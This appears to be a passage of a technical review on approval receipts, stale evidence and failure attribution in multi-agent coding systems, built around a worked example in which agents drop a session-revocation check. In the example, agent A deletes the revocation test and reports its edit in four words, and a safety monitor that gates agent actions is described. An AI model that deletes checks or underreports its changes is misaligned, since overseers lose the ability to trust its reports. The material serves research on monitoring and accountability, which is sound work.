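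### Approvals that work once, for one version

At MewDesign, Pang and colleagues apply a similar rule to approvals. A person's approval becomes a receipt, *r*, which records who gave it, what action it allows, on which target, for which version, with what scope, when, and whether anyone has used it. An agent may act on the receipt only if it is valid in the project's current state, *G*:

valid(*r*, *G*) = trusted(actor) and target = target(*G*) and version = head(*G*) and allowed(action, scope) and not used and fresh(*r*, *G*)

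Here head(*G*) is the latest commit on the pull request, and fresh(*r*, *G*) covers expiry and similar conditions. Once an agent carries out the action, the receipt can't be used again. If anyone pushes a new commit, the receipt no longer matches, even if the pull request looks the same. Approval for the test environment never covers production, and approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next.

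The same rule applies to test evidence, so a work item can close only when every required claim has a passing record for the current head. This whole-repository binding needs no dependency graph, but even correcting a code comment requires new tests and a new approval for the pull request.

Pang and colleagues' audit covers 50 records from about two days in July 2026: 14 plans, 17 records of work in progress, 7 reviews, 5 locks on an exact version for testing, and 7 records of test evidence. Three of the five locked pull requests went on to a test release, but Pang and colleagues don't treat this as a success rate because the tasks were so different.

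One work item shows the rules in operation. The planning agent published a plan at 05:17. The system did not count a reply at 05:59 that added text to the approval phrase. A reply with only the exact phrase came at 08:03. A person approved an exact commit for testing at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that the new version was running and healthy. Requiring the exact phrase might also have caught the approvals "with one precondition" at Bashi AI, if the reviewer had put the condition in the approval itself.

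At 14:59, a review of the production version led to a new commit, and the system cancelled the old lock, approval and test evidence. It opened a replacement pull request at 15:01. At 15:56, the reviewing agent found that the CI results were green but were for an earlier state of the target branch, so it stopped. Checking the head commit alone would not have revealed this, because the result of a merge also depends on the target branch. This is a single episode, and Pang and colleagues did not inject faults to measure how often the rules would hold.

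A race also remains between checking the code and merging it. An agent reads the head, finds that it matches the receipt, and then asks GitHub to merge. If someone pushes a commit after the check but before the merge, the agent may merge a version that nobody approved. MewDesign's agents have a similar race when they record which of them is working on an item, because two agents can both find the item free and then both claim it. The usual remedy is to have the server compare the expected version and write the change in one operation, which fails if the version has changed. That works for one repository on one server, but the session-handling change needs three merges, and no single operation covers them all.

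### What stale evidence does to an agent

Stale evidence can mislead agents as well as gates. An agent that receives an old failure report may "fix" code that already works. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Looping Is Not Reliability* by keeping the code the same and varying only the evidence.

The experiment started with 30 short Python repair tasks and kept the 27 that had both a wrong and a correct version of the program. In each run, a model received one of these versions with evidence about it, and could revise the code or return it unchanged. There were four kinds of evidence for wrong programs and five for correct ones. With five random seeds, that makes 1,215 runs per model, or 2,430 for the two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model broke a correct program.

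| Evidence the model received | 7B model, out of 135 | 14B model, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current test report | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 2 | 17 |
| Old failure report from the wrong version | 12 | 34 |

For the larger model, the old report caused 22 percentage points more damage than a current one, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 37 points. None of the differences for the smaller model was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one of its tasks, the wrong program shifted letters by 12 places in the alphabet and the correct one by 4. Given the old report, the model changed 4 back to 12 with all five seeds. The report's information about the expected output was correct, but the fault it described was no longer in the code.

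Staleness accounts for only part of the damage. The larger model broke 17 correct programs after reading neutral text with no information about the task, so it seems prone to changing something whenever it is given text. Results with the old report and with the neutral text differed by about 13 points, which was not significant after the correction.

All 46 cases in the last row used reports from different code, so discarding any report whose code hash doesn't match the current program would have removed them. In new runs with the 7B model, Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that checked the evidence's version, tested each patch before accepting it, and kept the last good version. The model broke 13 of 135 initially correct programs without the policy and none with it. It repaired 100 initially incorrect programs without the policy and 93 with it. The policy missed the target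 Gao and colleagues had set in advance, because they couldn't rule out that it reduced correct completions by more than 5 points.

These are small models from 2024 working on single functions, so today's coding agents may react differently. *SWE-Shift* (2026) records one case in which GPT-5.6 Sol's source of evidence went out of date during a task. The agent switched back to the current source, but then edited the code and ran tests without fetching the evidence again. Supplying current information seems to help even when the old information is still there. Jarmak reports that adding current code snippets to stale ones reduced the share of outputs that didn't fit the current code by 47 to 65 percentage points, though on only 17 examples.

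### Claims that cover several repositories

None of these experiments covered several repositories, so the following extension is an unproven proposal. A claim about a combined state could store one version for each repository, such as library L1, service S1 and deployment D1. The claim would be fresh only if all three matched the versions the company was about to run together. Zuul already freezes such a set for each test job, so it could supply the versions.

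If a claim stored the exact commit of every repository, it would expire whenever any of them changed. With three repositories each merging ten changes a day, a claim about all three would expire every 48 minutes on average, and the result of an hour-long test would usually be out of date before the test finished. Cone hashes could make claims expire less often by including the hash of another repository's relevant code as an input. Tiwari and colleagues mention using a dependency's version hash this way, but only as future work. Including that hash would also help with agent B's upgrade, which changes a version number in a build file. The service's own code doesn't import that file, so a check based on the service repository's import graph could treat the old test claims as fresh.

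Sometimes nobody can recheck a claim because it depends on an outside service that has changed and whose new code isn't available. Hsu and colleagues label such claims "unprovable", a third outcome alongside "affected" and "unaffected". Their system withdraws the claim but leaves the working code in place. In their tests, a smaller model sorted old claims into these three groups better when it had claims tied to exact content than when it had ordinary notes, in all seven generated repositories. A larger model made few mistakes under any condition. The unprovable claims are the nearest tested case to a claim about another repository, since the content that changed was outside the project.

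The next table applies the proposal to the session-handling change.

| Claim | Versions it covers | What would expire it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library's tests pass, including the revocation test | Old library | A's edit | A reruns the remaining tests and they pass |
| The service's tests pass | Old service, old library | B's upgrade | B reruns them and they pass, because none revokes a session |
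| The deployment configuration is well formed | Old deployment | C's removal of the revocation service | C reruns the check and it passes |
| Nothing calls the revocation service | New library, upgraded service | Running or restoring the old library | C's removal loses its justification |
| A revoked session stops working immediately | None | Nothing | Nobody ever made this claim |

The claim about callers would be the most useful. If the company tried to merge C's change first, the gate would detect that the old library was still in use and block the merge, preventing the outage. After the laptop theft, an engineer who reverted B's upgrade would bring back a library that needs the revocation service, and the expired claim would show that the service has to be restored first. This only works if the gate has a record that C's removal depends on that claim, and if it checks rollbacks as well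 as merges.

Expiry helps much less with the security fault. A's edit expires the old result that included the revocation test, but if the gate requires only that "the library's tests pass", a new run without that test satisfies it. The gate would have to require the revocation test by name. B's and C's claims expire and are renewed in the same way, and every renewed claim is true.

Nobody ever made the claim that mattered to the user, so a check for outdated claims would not have flagged it. *Assurance Envelopes* suggests starting from a list of required claims and reporting any that lack sufficient support. If that list had included "a revoked session fails at its next request", the gate would have reported the claim as missing until somebody tested it on the three versions together. The list would have to come from the user's original message, because the planner's briefs left out this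 condition.

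## What counts as the first unsafe decision

After the laptop theft, the company will want to know where the work first went wrong. The planner left out a condition, agent A removed a check, agent B upgraded without adding one, and somebody deployed the result. Each of these is arguably the first unsafe decision, and published definitions lead to different answers.

### Three definitions

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, start from a failed run, τ, and write Z(τ) = 1 for failure and Z(τ) = 0 for success. To test step t, they imagine replacing its action with a correct one. Everything before t stays the same, and everything after it changes as needed to be correct too. If τ(t) is the resulting run, step t is a **decisive error** when

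Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, they take the earliest. Later work has kept this idea. For example, *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different test for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point of **inevitable failure**:

t\* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails.

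Until t\*, somebody could still have saved the run.

Both definitions are about failing a task. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, needed labels for danger instead, because they were training a monitor that decides before each action whether an agent may go ahead. They mark three points in an unsafe run:

- the signal, s, is the first step at which the risk is visible in the record so far;
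- the boundary, b, is the step that breaks the safety rule;
- the last preventable step, h, is the latest one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

The three steps always satisfy s ≤ b ≤ h. The labelling instructions describe h slightly differently, as the earliest action that irreversibly changes something outside the agent or otherwise brings about the harm. The two descriptions are compatible because the monitor acts before the action runs, so it can still prevent the harm at h. **Boundary crossing**, step b, is the closest of the three to a first unsafe decision.

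### The definitions applied to the session-handling change

Suppose the run fails if the service in production accepts a revoked session. The six steps of the example then give three different answers.

| Definition | Step | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 1: the planner omits the condition | The agents would have followed a complete brief |
| Boundary crossing | 4: B's upgrade creates the first combination of versions that would accept a revoked session | The safety rule covers the service, not the library alone |
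| Inevitable failure | 6: the company deploys the changes | Somebody could still have stopped the deployment |

Zhang and colleagues' definition partly includes the assumption behind step 1, since it lets the later steps become correct. But this also makes nearly every mistake in the example decisive. A could have kept the check (step 2) or reported the new requirement (step 3). B could have added a check (step 4), C could have reported the missing caller (step 5), and the company could have tested revocation before deploying (step 6). The planner is singled out because the rule is to take the earliest decisive mistake.

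The boundary depends on the written rule. If the company forbids any library version that skips the revocation check, A crosses the boundary at step 2. The signal depends on what the monitor has access to. A monitor with the user's message could detect the missing condition at step 1, while one with only the repositories has nothing to detect until A deletes the revocation test.

The step at which failure becomes inevitable depends on how likely a safe outcome must be to count as feasible. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so almost any continuation has some chance of happening. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 50% after step 1, 30% after step 2, 20% after step 3, 8% after step 4, 5% after step 5 and zero after step 6. Failure becomes inevitable at step 6 if "inevitable" means that a safe outcome has no chance at all, but at step 4 if it means a chance below 10%.

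The decisive error is the most useful of the three for repair because it points to something the company can change, in this case how the planner writes briefs. It is less useful for prevention because nobody can identify it until the run has ended. A monitor can use only the information available at the time, so it needs the signal and the boundary. The point of inevitable failure shows where the last check has to be.

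None of the definitions settles who is responsible, though Chen and colleagues come closest. In their scheme, an early mistake is recoverable if a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier. They intended this for debugging, but it resembles how people assign blame at work. The scheme doesn't help much with the session-handling change, because nobody was assigned to test revocation.

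### A failed task and an unsafe act

Suppose an engineer tests revocation just before step 6 and cancels the deployment. Production never accepts a revoked session, so by the definition above the run hasn't failed. It therefore has no decisive error and no point of inevitable failure, even though B's upgrade crossed the boundary. A company that studies only failed runs would overlook this near miss.

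Such cases may be common. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues, in their failure taxonomy, found verification failures "frequently even in successful runs". The labelling instructions for *StepSafe* go further and count an attempted irreversible operation as unsafe even if it fails.

The reverse also happens. If B's upgrade merges alone, the task has failed because the service doesn't build, but no customer is in danger.

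It helps to define the unsafe outcome separately from the task. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing accidents among machines and software agents, has the operator declare the outcome as a condition on the recorded state of the world or of the work. That condition can then replace Z in the formulas for decisive error and inevitable failure. If the company declares that no combination of versions in its repositories may accept a revoked session, the point of inevitable failure moves from step 6 to step 4, where the boundary already was. The disagreement in the table is therefore partly about which outcome to investigate rather than how to trace it.

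### Errors that need each other and errors that don't

Neither A's change nor B's is dangerous alone, but together they make the service accept revoked sessions. Labeling only one step as the first unsafe decision will therefore understate the other's role.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures a step's effect by having the same agent make the decision again, rerunning every later step, and counting how often the bad outcome returns. Suppose that on a rerun A wrongly removes the check 30% of the time, B wrongly adds no check 30% of the time, and the harm requires both mistakes. Restarting at A's step brings the harm back in 9% of runs, a drop of 91 percentage points from the original run, where the harm occurred. Restarting at B's step, with A's change in place, brings it back in 30%, a drop of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, even though rerunning both steps lowers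 the rate of harm by only 91.

The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing up a joint result, avoids the double counting. It fixes the decisions as they actually happened, one at a time, and averages each decision's contribution over the possible orders. The harm occurs in 9% of runs with neither decision fixed, 30% with only one fixed, and 100% with both fixed. A's decision therefore contributes 21 points if it is fixed first and 70 if it is fixed second, an average of 45.5, and B's average is the same. In a synthetic test with this structure, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two decisions and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

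To name a single step, Shah takes the *latest* one at which a rerun still makes a clear difference. An early, harmless step can appear to matter because restarting there also reruns the bad decisions that followed. Here Shah's rule gives B, whereas taking the earliest decisive error gives the planner.

A different problem arises when several errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the company has a second service, for its mobile app, and agent D upgrades it while B upgrades the first one. D also leaves out the revocation check. Whoever has the laptop can now get in through either service, so correcting only one agent's work wouldn't keep them out, and neither error counts as decisive when tested alone. Zhang and colleagues' definition can correct a second mistake that comes later, but that doesn't help here because B and D are working in parallel.

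The literature on actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event, deals with this case directly. Du and Chen use a definition that goes back to Halpern and Pearl. A set of events X caused an outcome if changing all of X would have prevented it, possibly while holding another set of events W as they actually were, and if no smaller part of X would have been enough. Each cause receives the grade

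ρ = 1 / (number of events in X + number of events in W).

In the mobile example, B's and D's upgrades together form one such X, and W is empty, so each upgrade has a grade of 1/2. A's change has a grade of 1, since undoing it alone would have protected both services. The grades needn't add up to 1 because they are not shares. In the original example, A and B each have a grade of 1 because either could have prevented the harm, while the Shapley value divides the effect equally between them.

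Du and Chen first discard anything that didn't affect the outcome. If another agent had deleted the revocation check on a branch that nobody merged, the deletion would have a grade of zero, however bad the edit was. C's removal of the revocation service also has a grade of zero for the security fault, because the new library accepts revoked sessions whether or not that service is running.

### Things nobody did

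Several of the mistakes in the example are omissions that don't appear in the log, such as the missing condition, the check B didn't add and the combined test that nobody ran.

Du and Chen count an omission as a cause only when a rule required the action. Otherwise, every employee's failure to test revocation that week would count, since any of them could have done it. Following the law of negligence, they also report separately what duty applied, whether someone breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed.

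The next table applies this to the example, supposing that the company had written down four duties in advance.

| Who | Duty | Breach | Did the breach make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Pass on every condition the user sets | Yes | Yes, if the agents would have obeyed |
| A | Report any check it hands over to callers | Yes, because it put this only in the changelog | Yes, if the planner would have told B |
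| B | Read the changelog before upgrading | Yes | Yes, if B would have added the check |
| C | Report a service that has lost its last caller | Yes | Only if somebody would have acted on the report |

C's row shows why omissions need separate treatment. Undoing C's removal would not have stopped the thief, but a report from C might have. C's failure to report was a breach only if the company had given C a duty to report.

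This is more informative than naming a single cause, although much of the last column is conditional. Du and Chen require a rerun before they report a cause, and they intend the result to inform human and legal judgment. They tested the method on accident scenarios and on language models solving maths problems, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on software changes like these.

### What counts as a correct replacement

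Each of these tests compares what happened with an alternative that somebody has to choose. In A's case, at least two alternatives are reasonable. One engineer may think the library should handle revocation, so A should have kept the check. Another may prefer every service to do its own check, in which case A's edit was acceptable and the error was leaving it out of the four-word report. Both engineers would be reading the log correctly, but they would label different steps as the first unsafe decision.

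*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of disagreement in up to about 60% of cases when three experts independently marked every step of failed runs. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to agree on a single step, but they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and found the severity of mistakes partly subjective.

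When a language model chooses the replacement for a step, the result depends on how many replacements it tries. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a model proposes K replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible for the failure if any of them makes the run succeed. If each replacement had an independent 10% chance of success, a step would count as responsible 10% of the time with one replacement and 65% of the time with ten.

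The size of the correction also matters. In *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model that proposes corrections receives the right answer, along with instructions to change as little as possible and not to reveal the whole solution. Without such a limit, a correction could put finished code for all three repositories in the planner's first message, and step 1 would be decisive in almost any run. In this example, the smallest correction adds one sentence to the briefs. After a correction, AgenTracer simulates the later steps again instead of assuming they become correct, so a run may have no decisive error if the agents keep making mistakes.

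The comparison also has to specify what else stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of what an agent is told from its total effect. The company could add the missing condition to B's brief and leave A's library as it was, which would measure how much the information mattered to B. Or it could restart from step 1 with complete briefs. A would then probably leave the check alone, and B would have a different library to upgrade to. The restart is the better test of the planner's omission because it includes A's response. In both cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want someone to run the comparison, because readers can't tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it.

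### "Earliest" among parallel agents

The models behind decisive error and inevitable failure have exactly one agent act at each step, so the steps form a single sequence, but the actions of subagents working in parallel do not. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) notes that a log has to put simultaneous actions in some order, which mixes real dependencies with orderings that only reflect timing.

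Computer scientists have an older way to describe this, the happened-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced for networks of computers. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives it as three rules:

1. If one process does a and then b, a happened before b.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events that these rules don't connect are unordered, so the rules define a partial order, in which only some pairs of events have a definite sequence.

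For the session-handling change, reading a commit can count as receiving a message. The planner's briefs (step 1) then happened before A's edit (step 2), which happened before A's report (step 3), B's upgrade (step 4) and C's removal (step 5), because B and C both acted on what A had changed. The deployment (step 6) came after all of them. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are unordered relative to one another, so a log could list them in any of six sequences.

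This doesn't affect the claim about the planner, because step 1 happened before everything else. The claim about which edit crossed the boundary is less secure. Suppose B had changed the version number without waiting to see A's edit. The two edits would then be unordered, and the unsafe combination would exist once both were in place. Whichever edit the log listed second would appear to cross the boundary, even though the agents' work would be the same in either case.

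"Earliest" can mean at least three things in such a case:

- **The lowest time in the log.** This always gives an answer, but between unordered steps it may only show which machine was faster.
- **An error with no other error before it.** Several steps can meet this description, and an honest report would name them all.
- **The smallest unsafe history.** A history here is a set of steps that includes everything that happened before any of its members. In the original example, steps 1, 2 and 4 are the smallest history that produces a combination accepting revoked sessions, whatever order the log gives to steps 3, 4 and 5.

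When two subtasks are dangerous only together, the smallest unsafe history seems the best choice because it describes a state and doesn't require choosing between the agents that produced it. The test for inevitable failure can also use histories, by looking for the smallest one from which every continuation fails. There may still be more than one smallest history. For example, if B and D upgrade separate services, either upgrade could be dangerous in combination with A's change.

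Monitoring tools can work out these histories as agents run. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026), every message carries counters showing the recipient how many of each agent's events came before it. But the counters only establish which events could have influenced others. Everything A did before sending its report happened before the planner read the report, though the planner learned only four words about that work. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) makes the same point about nesting. Unless a parent inspects its subagent's work, it has no principled way to decide which of the subagent's internal steps affected the parent's next step.

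### The case for naming one step

Reporting a single step can still be sensible. An engineer who has to improve the system needs somewhere to start, and a complete list of contributing edits and missing checks may not provide that. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave existing multi-agent systems feedback about the step that AgenTracer had located, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. One location was evidently enough to be useful, though this doesn't prove that AgenTracer found the only cause, or even the right one every time.

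It also makes sense to prefer an early step, because restoring the condition to the briefs could have prevented all three agents' mistakes, while correcting B alone would have protected only one service.

When experts disagree, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, with those that everyone marked first. This gives the engineer a starting point and keeps the other plausible answers on the list.

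A single answer is easier to defend if it includes its assumptions. The company could report that the planner's omission was the earliest decisive error behind production accepting revoked sessions, assuming complete briefs would have led the agents to preserve revocation. An engineer can test that assumption by rerunning the job with the missing sentence restored. The finding would be a poor basis for assigning blame, though, because it leaves out B, and B could also have made the theft harmless by adding one check.

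## How well the first error can be located

For ordinary code, programmers can quickly and dependably find the change that introduced a fault by using bisection to search the commit history. Bisection can identify agent A's edit or agent B's upgrade, but not the planner's omission, which isn't in any commit, so the investigator also has to read the agents' logs. Language models can help, but in published tests they usually name the wrong step unless the log is very short.

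### Bisection over commits

Git has a built-in command for bisection. The programmer supplies a test, an older commit that passes it (good) and a newer one that fails it (bad).

1. Git checks out a commit about halfway between the two.
2. The programmer, or a script, runs the test on it.
3. If the test passes, this commit becomes the new good one. If it fails, it becomes the new bad one.
4. The search repeats until the good and bad commits are neighbours. The bad one introduced the fault.

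Each test halves the number of candidates, so *n* commits need about log₂ *n* tests, or about 10 for a thousand commits and 20 for a million.

Binary search requires an ordered history, in which each commit builds on the ones before it. It also requires a reliable test, because one wrong result permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the history. If each result in a ten-test search has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Running every test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, but it takes 30 test runs instead of ten.

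For bisection to reliably find the first error, the fault also has to persist once introduced. If a programmer adds a fault, fixes it and later brings it back, bisection still finds a commit where good turns to bad, but that commit may not be the first one.

All three conditions can easily hold within the library repository, where bisection would find A's edit in a few minutes. A deleted the revocation test, so the engineer would need a copy from outside the current code.

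### When the fault needs two repositories

The session fault involves changes in two repositories, and bisecting each repository separately gives a different answer. The search ends at A's edit in the library and at B's upgrade in the service. It can't start in the deployment repository, because every version of that repository accepts revoked sessions when combined with the current library and service, so the search has no good version to start from. Both answers are correct, but they don't show which change came first or that the fault needs both.

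The engineer could instead search the combined states in the order in which the company merged the changes. The test would have to sign a customer in, confirm that the session works, revoke it and try it again. Without the confirmation, an outage would look like a pass, because a service that rejects every session also rejects revoked ones. Git lets the engineer skip versions that can't be tested, which here means those that don't build or that cause an outage. The table shows what remains after these are skipped, given that the state before the merges is good and the state after all three is bad.

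| Merge order | After the first merge | After the second merge | Change that bisection blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Good | Bad | B |
| A, C, B | Good | Untestable | B or C |
| B, A, C | Untestable | Bad | A or B |
| Any other | Untestable | Untestable | A, B or C |

Only one order gives a single answer, and it blames B simply because B's change merged after A's.

This search also needs a reliable record of the order of the changes. If each of the three repositories has had 100 commits since the last good release, there are about a million combined states. Sorting the commits by merge time reduces these to a sequence of about 300, which can be searched in nine tests. That sequence matches what ran in production only if production always used the newest version of everything. The service was pinned to an older library for part of the time, so the engineer needs to know which versions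 the company deployed together.

Delta debugging suits linked changes better. It tests subsets of the changes and looks for a smallest set that causes the failure. Here it would return A's and B's changes together. It can be slow, because in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of changes.

Even that result traces the error only as far as the code. The planner had left the user's condition out of the briefs for both A and B. An engineer who sees only their commits will restore the revocation check, but the planner may later drop a different condition.

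### Having a model read the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to search a failed run's log for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
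- **Binary search.** The model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

A model using binary search to find the first error in a log can only judge which half looks worse, whereas a programmer bisecting commits can test the code at the halfway point. If each judgment were right 80% of the time, the seven judgments needed for a 100-step log would lead to the right step 21% of the time.

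The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are general questions that require searching the web and working with files. In 126 of the failures, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, with logs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 31, 30 and 23 hours labelling the failures, an average of about 27 minutes per failure. They settled uncertain labels by discussion.

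The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, from different methods. The next table averages the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
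| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

A model given the whole log can often identify which agent made the error, but it identifies the exact step less often than random guessing would. Guessing does well here partly because many of the logs are short. On the Magentic-One logs alone, binary search found the step 6.9% of the time, which corresponds to choosing the correct half slightly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. All three methods had close to zero accuracy on logs of more than 92 steps.

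The task is hard partly because failed runs contain many mistakes. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, an average of 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, and the agents later repaired 62% of the other 331. A model that stops at the first mistake will therefore often stop at one that did no harm.

### Working backwards from the failure

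Another approach starts from the visible failure and traces back through only the steps that influenced it, which together are called a backward slice. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows data dependencies, where one step uses something another step produced, and control dependencies, where one step determines whether another happens.

In the session-handling example, the visible failure is that the service accepts a revoked session. The slice grows like this:

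| Starting from | The slice adds | Because |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted session | Step 6: the deployment | It put these versions into production (data) |
| Step 6 | Step 4: B's upgrade | It set the library version that the service uses (data) |
| Step 4 | Step 2: A's edit | That version contains A's code (data) |
| Steps 2 and 4 | Step 1: the planner's briefs | A and B worked from them (data), and the planner decided to start both agents (control) |
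| Step 1 | The user's request | The planner wrote the briefs from it (data) |

The investigator can rule out C's removal of the revocation service (step 5), because the new library never calls that service. In a real log, C's work might be fifty tool calls, and the investigator could ignore all of them.

The investigator then reads the slice from its earliest step and looks for the first step that went wrong. Comparing the user's request with the briefs reveals the missing condition. If the log begins with the briefs, the investigator has nothing to compare them with, and A's edit is the first step that looks wrong.

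The slice also drops A's four-word report (step 3) because B's upgrade didn't depend on it. But if A had mentioned in the report that callers must now check for revocation, the planner could have told B. A slice contains the steps that helped cause the failure, and can therefore miss a step that would have prevented the failure if done properly.

Finding the links can be difficult too. Chang and colleagues have a model read the agent program's source code to work out which components feed which others. This would miss the link from A's edit to B's upgrade, because that link runs through a published package. They judged their method by whether it improved the agents. With revised instructions, success on a benchmark of formally verified software rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the slices led to the right step.

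*DCFA* is stricter about what counts as a link. It connects one step to a later one only if the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was plausibly enough to cause it. When a failure needs two causes, as the session fault does, a strict judge could reject both links under the second requirement because neither cause is enough alone.

### Graphs of how an error spreads

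Some newer methods build a graph of the whole run before they look for the error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which divides the log into subtasks and has a model write down what each should have achieved. CHIEF checks the subtasks from last to first, then the agents within suspicious subtasks, then those agents' steps. It rules out errors that an earlier step caused or a later step repaired.

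*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first traces information back from the final failure, then goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which one, if repaired, would have prevented the failure. The method doesn't rerun the task with the repair, so this judgment is untested.

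These methods do much better on Who&When than the three simpler ones. Without the correct answers, the best simple method found the exact step of the first error in 8.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 16.6% of the short logs. Liao and colleagues report 32.8% and 50.0% with the same model, GPT-4o.

It is less clear which of the new methods is best. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, their own method comes first on both sets of logs, while CHIEF finds the step in 29.3% of the Magentic-One logs and 45.6% of the short ones. But the lead over CHIEF on the Magentic-One logs is two logs out of 58, and CHIEF's own paper reports 52.0% on the short logs, which would put CHIEF ahead there. When Qi and colleagues ran CHIEF, they got only 19.0% on the Magentic-One logs and 41.3% on the short ones. Liao and colleagues' method fell to between 24.6% and 29.3% on the Magentic-One logs with three other models.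 The choice of model and the details of the setup evidently matter about as much as the choice between the two methods.

### Complete logs and replay

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full prompt and context it received. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their dataset, TraceElephant, records both for 220 failed runs from three systems, including 44 from SWE-Agent, a coding agent that works alone.

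With tools to search each log and access to the full record, a model found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Step accuracy depended most on the agents' inputs. Removing them alone reduced it to 19%, while removing the description of the system and its configuration reduced it to 23%. These results are a good reason to save the inputs while the agents run. For the session-handling change, the inputs would include the user's request and the brief that each agent received.

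Early errors were the hardest to find in the Magentic-One runs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early planning mistake, such as the planner's omission, may not produce anything visibly wrong until much later. The other two systems showed no such trend.

TraceElephant also includes the software needed to rerun each system. An investigator can correct a suspected step, let the agents continue from there, and see whether they succeed. This seems like the closest equivalent to the test that bisection relies on, but it raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. In the 44 SWE-Agent runs, replay added two correct answers.

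*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains why replay can be unstable. Changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate, so the new run may differ from the old one in many ways besides the correction. Agents' behavior is also partly random. If a job succeeds 40% of the time when rerun unchanged, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. The investigator should run the job several times with the correction and several times without it.

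For a fair replay, the company would have to return all three repositories, the package store and the shared test environment to their earlier states. It would then add the missing sentence to the briefs and run all the agents again. The company can restore its own repositories, but it can't take back emails the agents have sent or undo changes to outside services since then.

### Longer runs

A team of agents working on three repositories will usually produce a much longer log than those in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. Most (685) come from a travel-planning benchmark, and others come from tasks involving websites, everyday services, coding and command-line work. None has an artificially inserted error.

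Twenty-two graduate students in computer science marked the responsible role and the root step, meaning the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. Two experts settled the disagreements. Half of the root steps came at least 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28% of the runs, more than 100 steps followed the root step.

The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The benchmark comes with its own method, RCTA, which reached 24.1%. It works in two stages:

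1. It splits the log into segments and summarises them. It uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps.
2. For each suspicious step, it finds the latest earlier instruction to that agent, if the log contains one. A model compares the two and decides whether the agent introduced the error or followed an instruction that was already wrong.

RCTA named the right role in 51.1% of runs. Always guessing the most common role for each type of task would be right in 40.3%, and all five existing methods did worse than that. The percentages therefore overstate how much better the methods are at finding the role than at finding the step.

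Using a stronger model with RCTA improved accuracy modestly. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, with the five sources weighted equally, RCTA found the step with the first error 27.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model in the main test, and 30.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol found the step 17.0% of the time when it read the whole log without RCTA.

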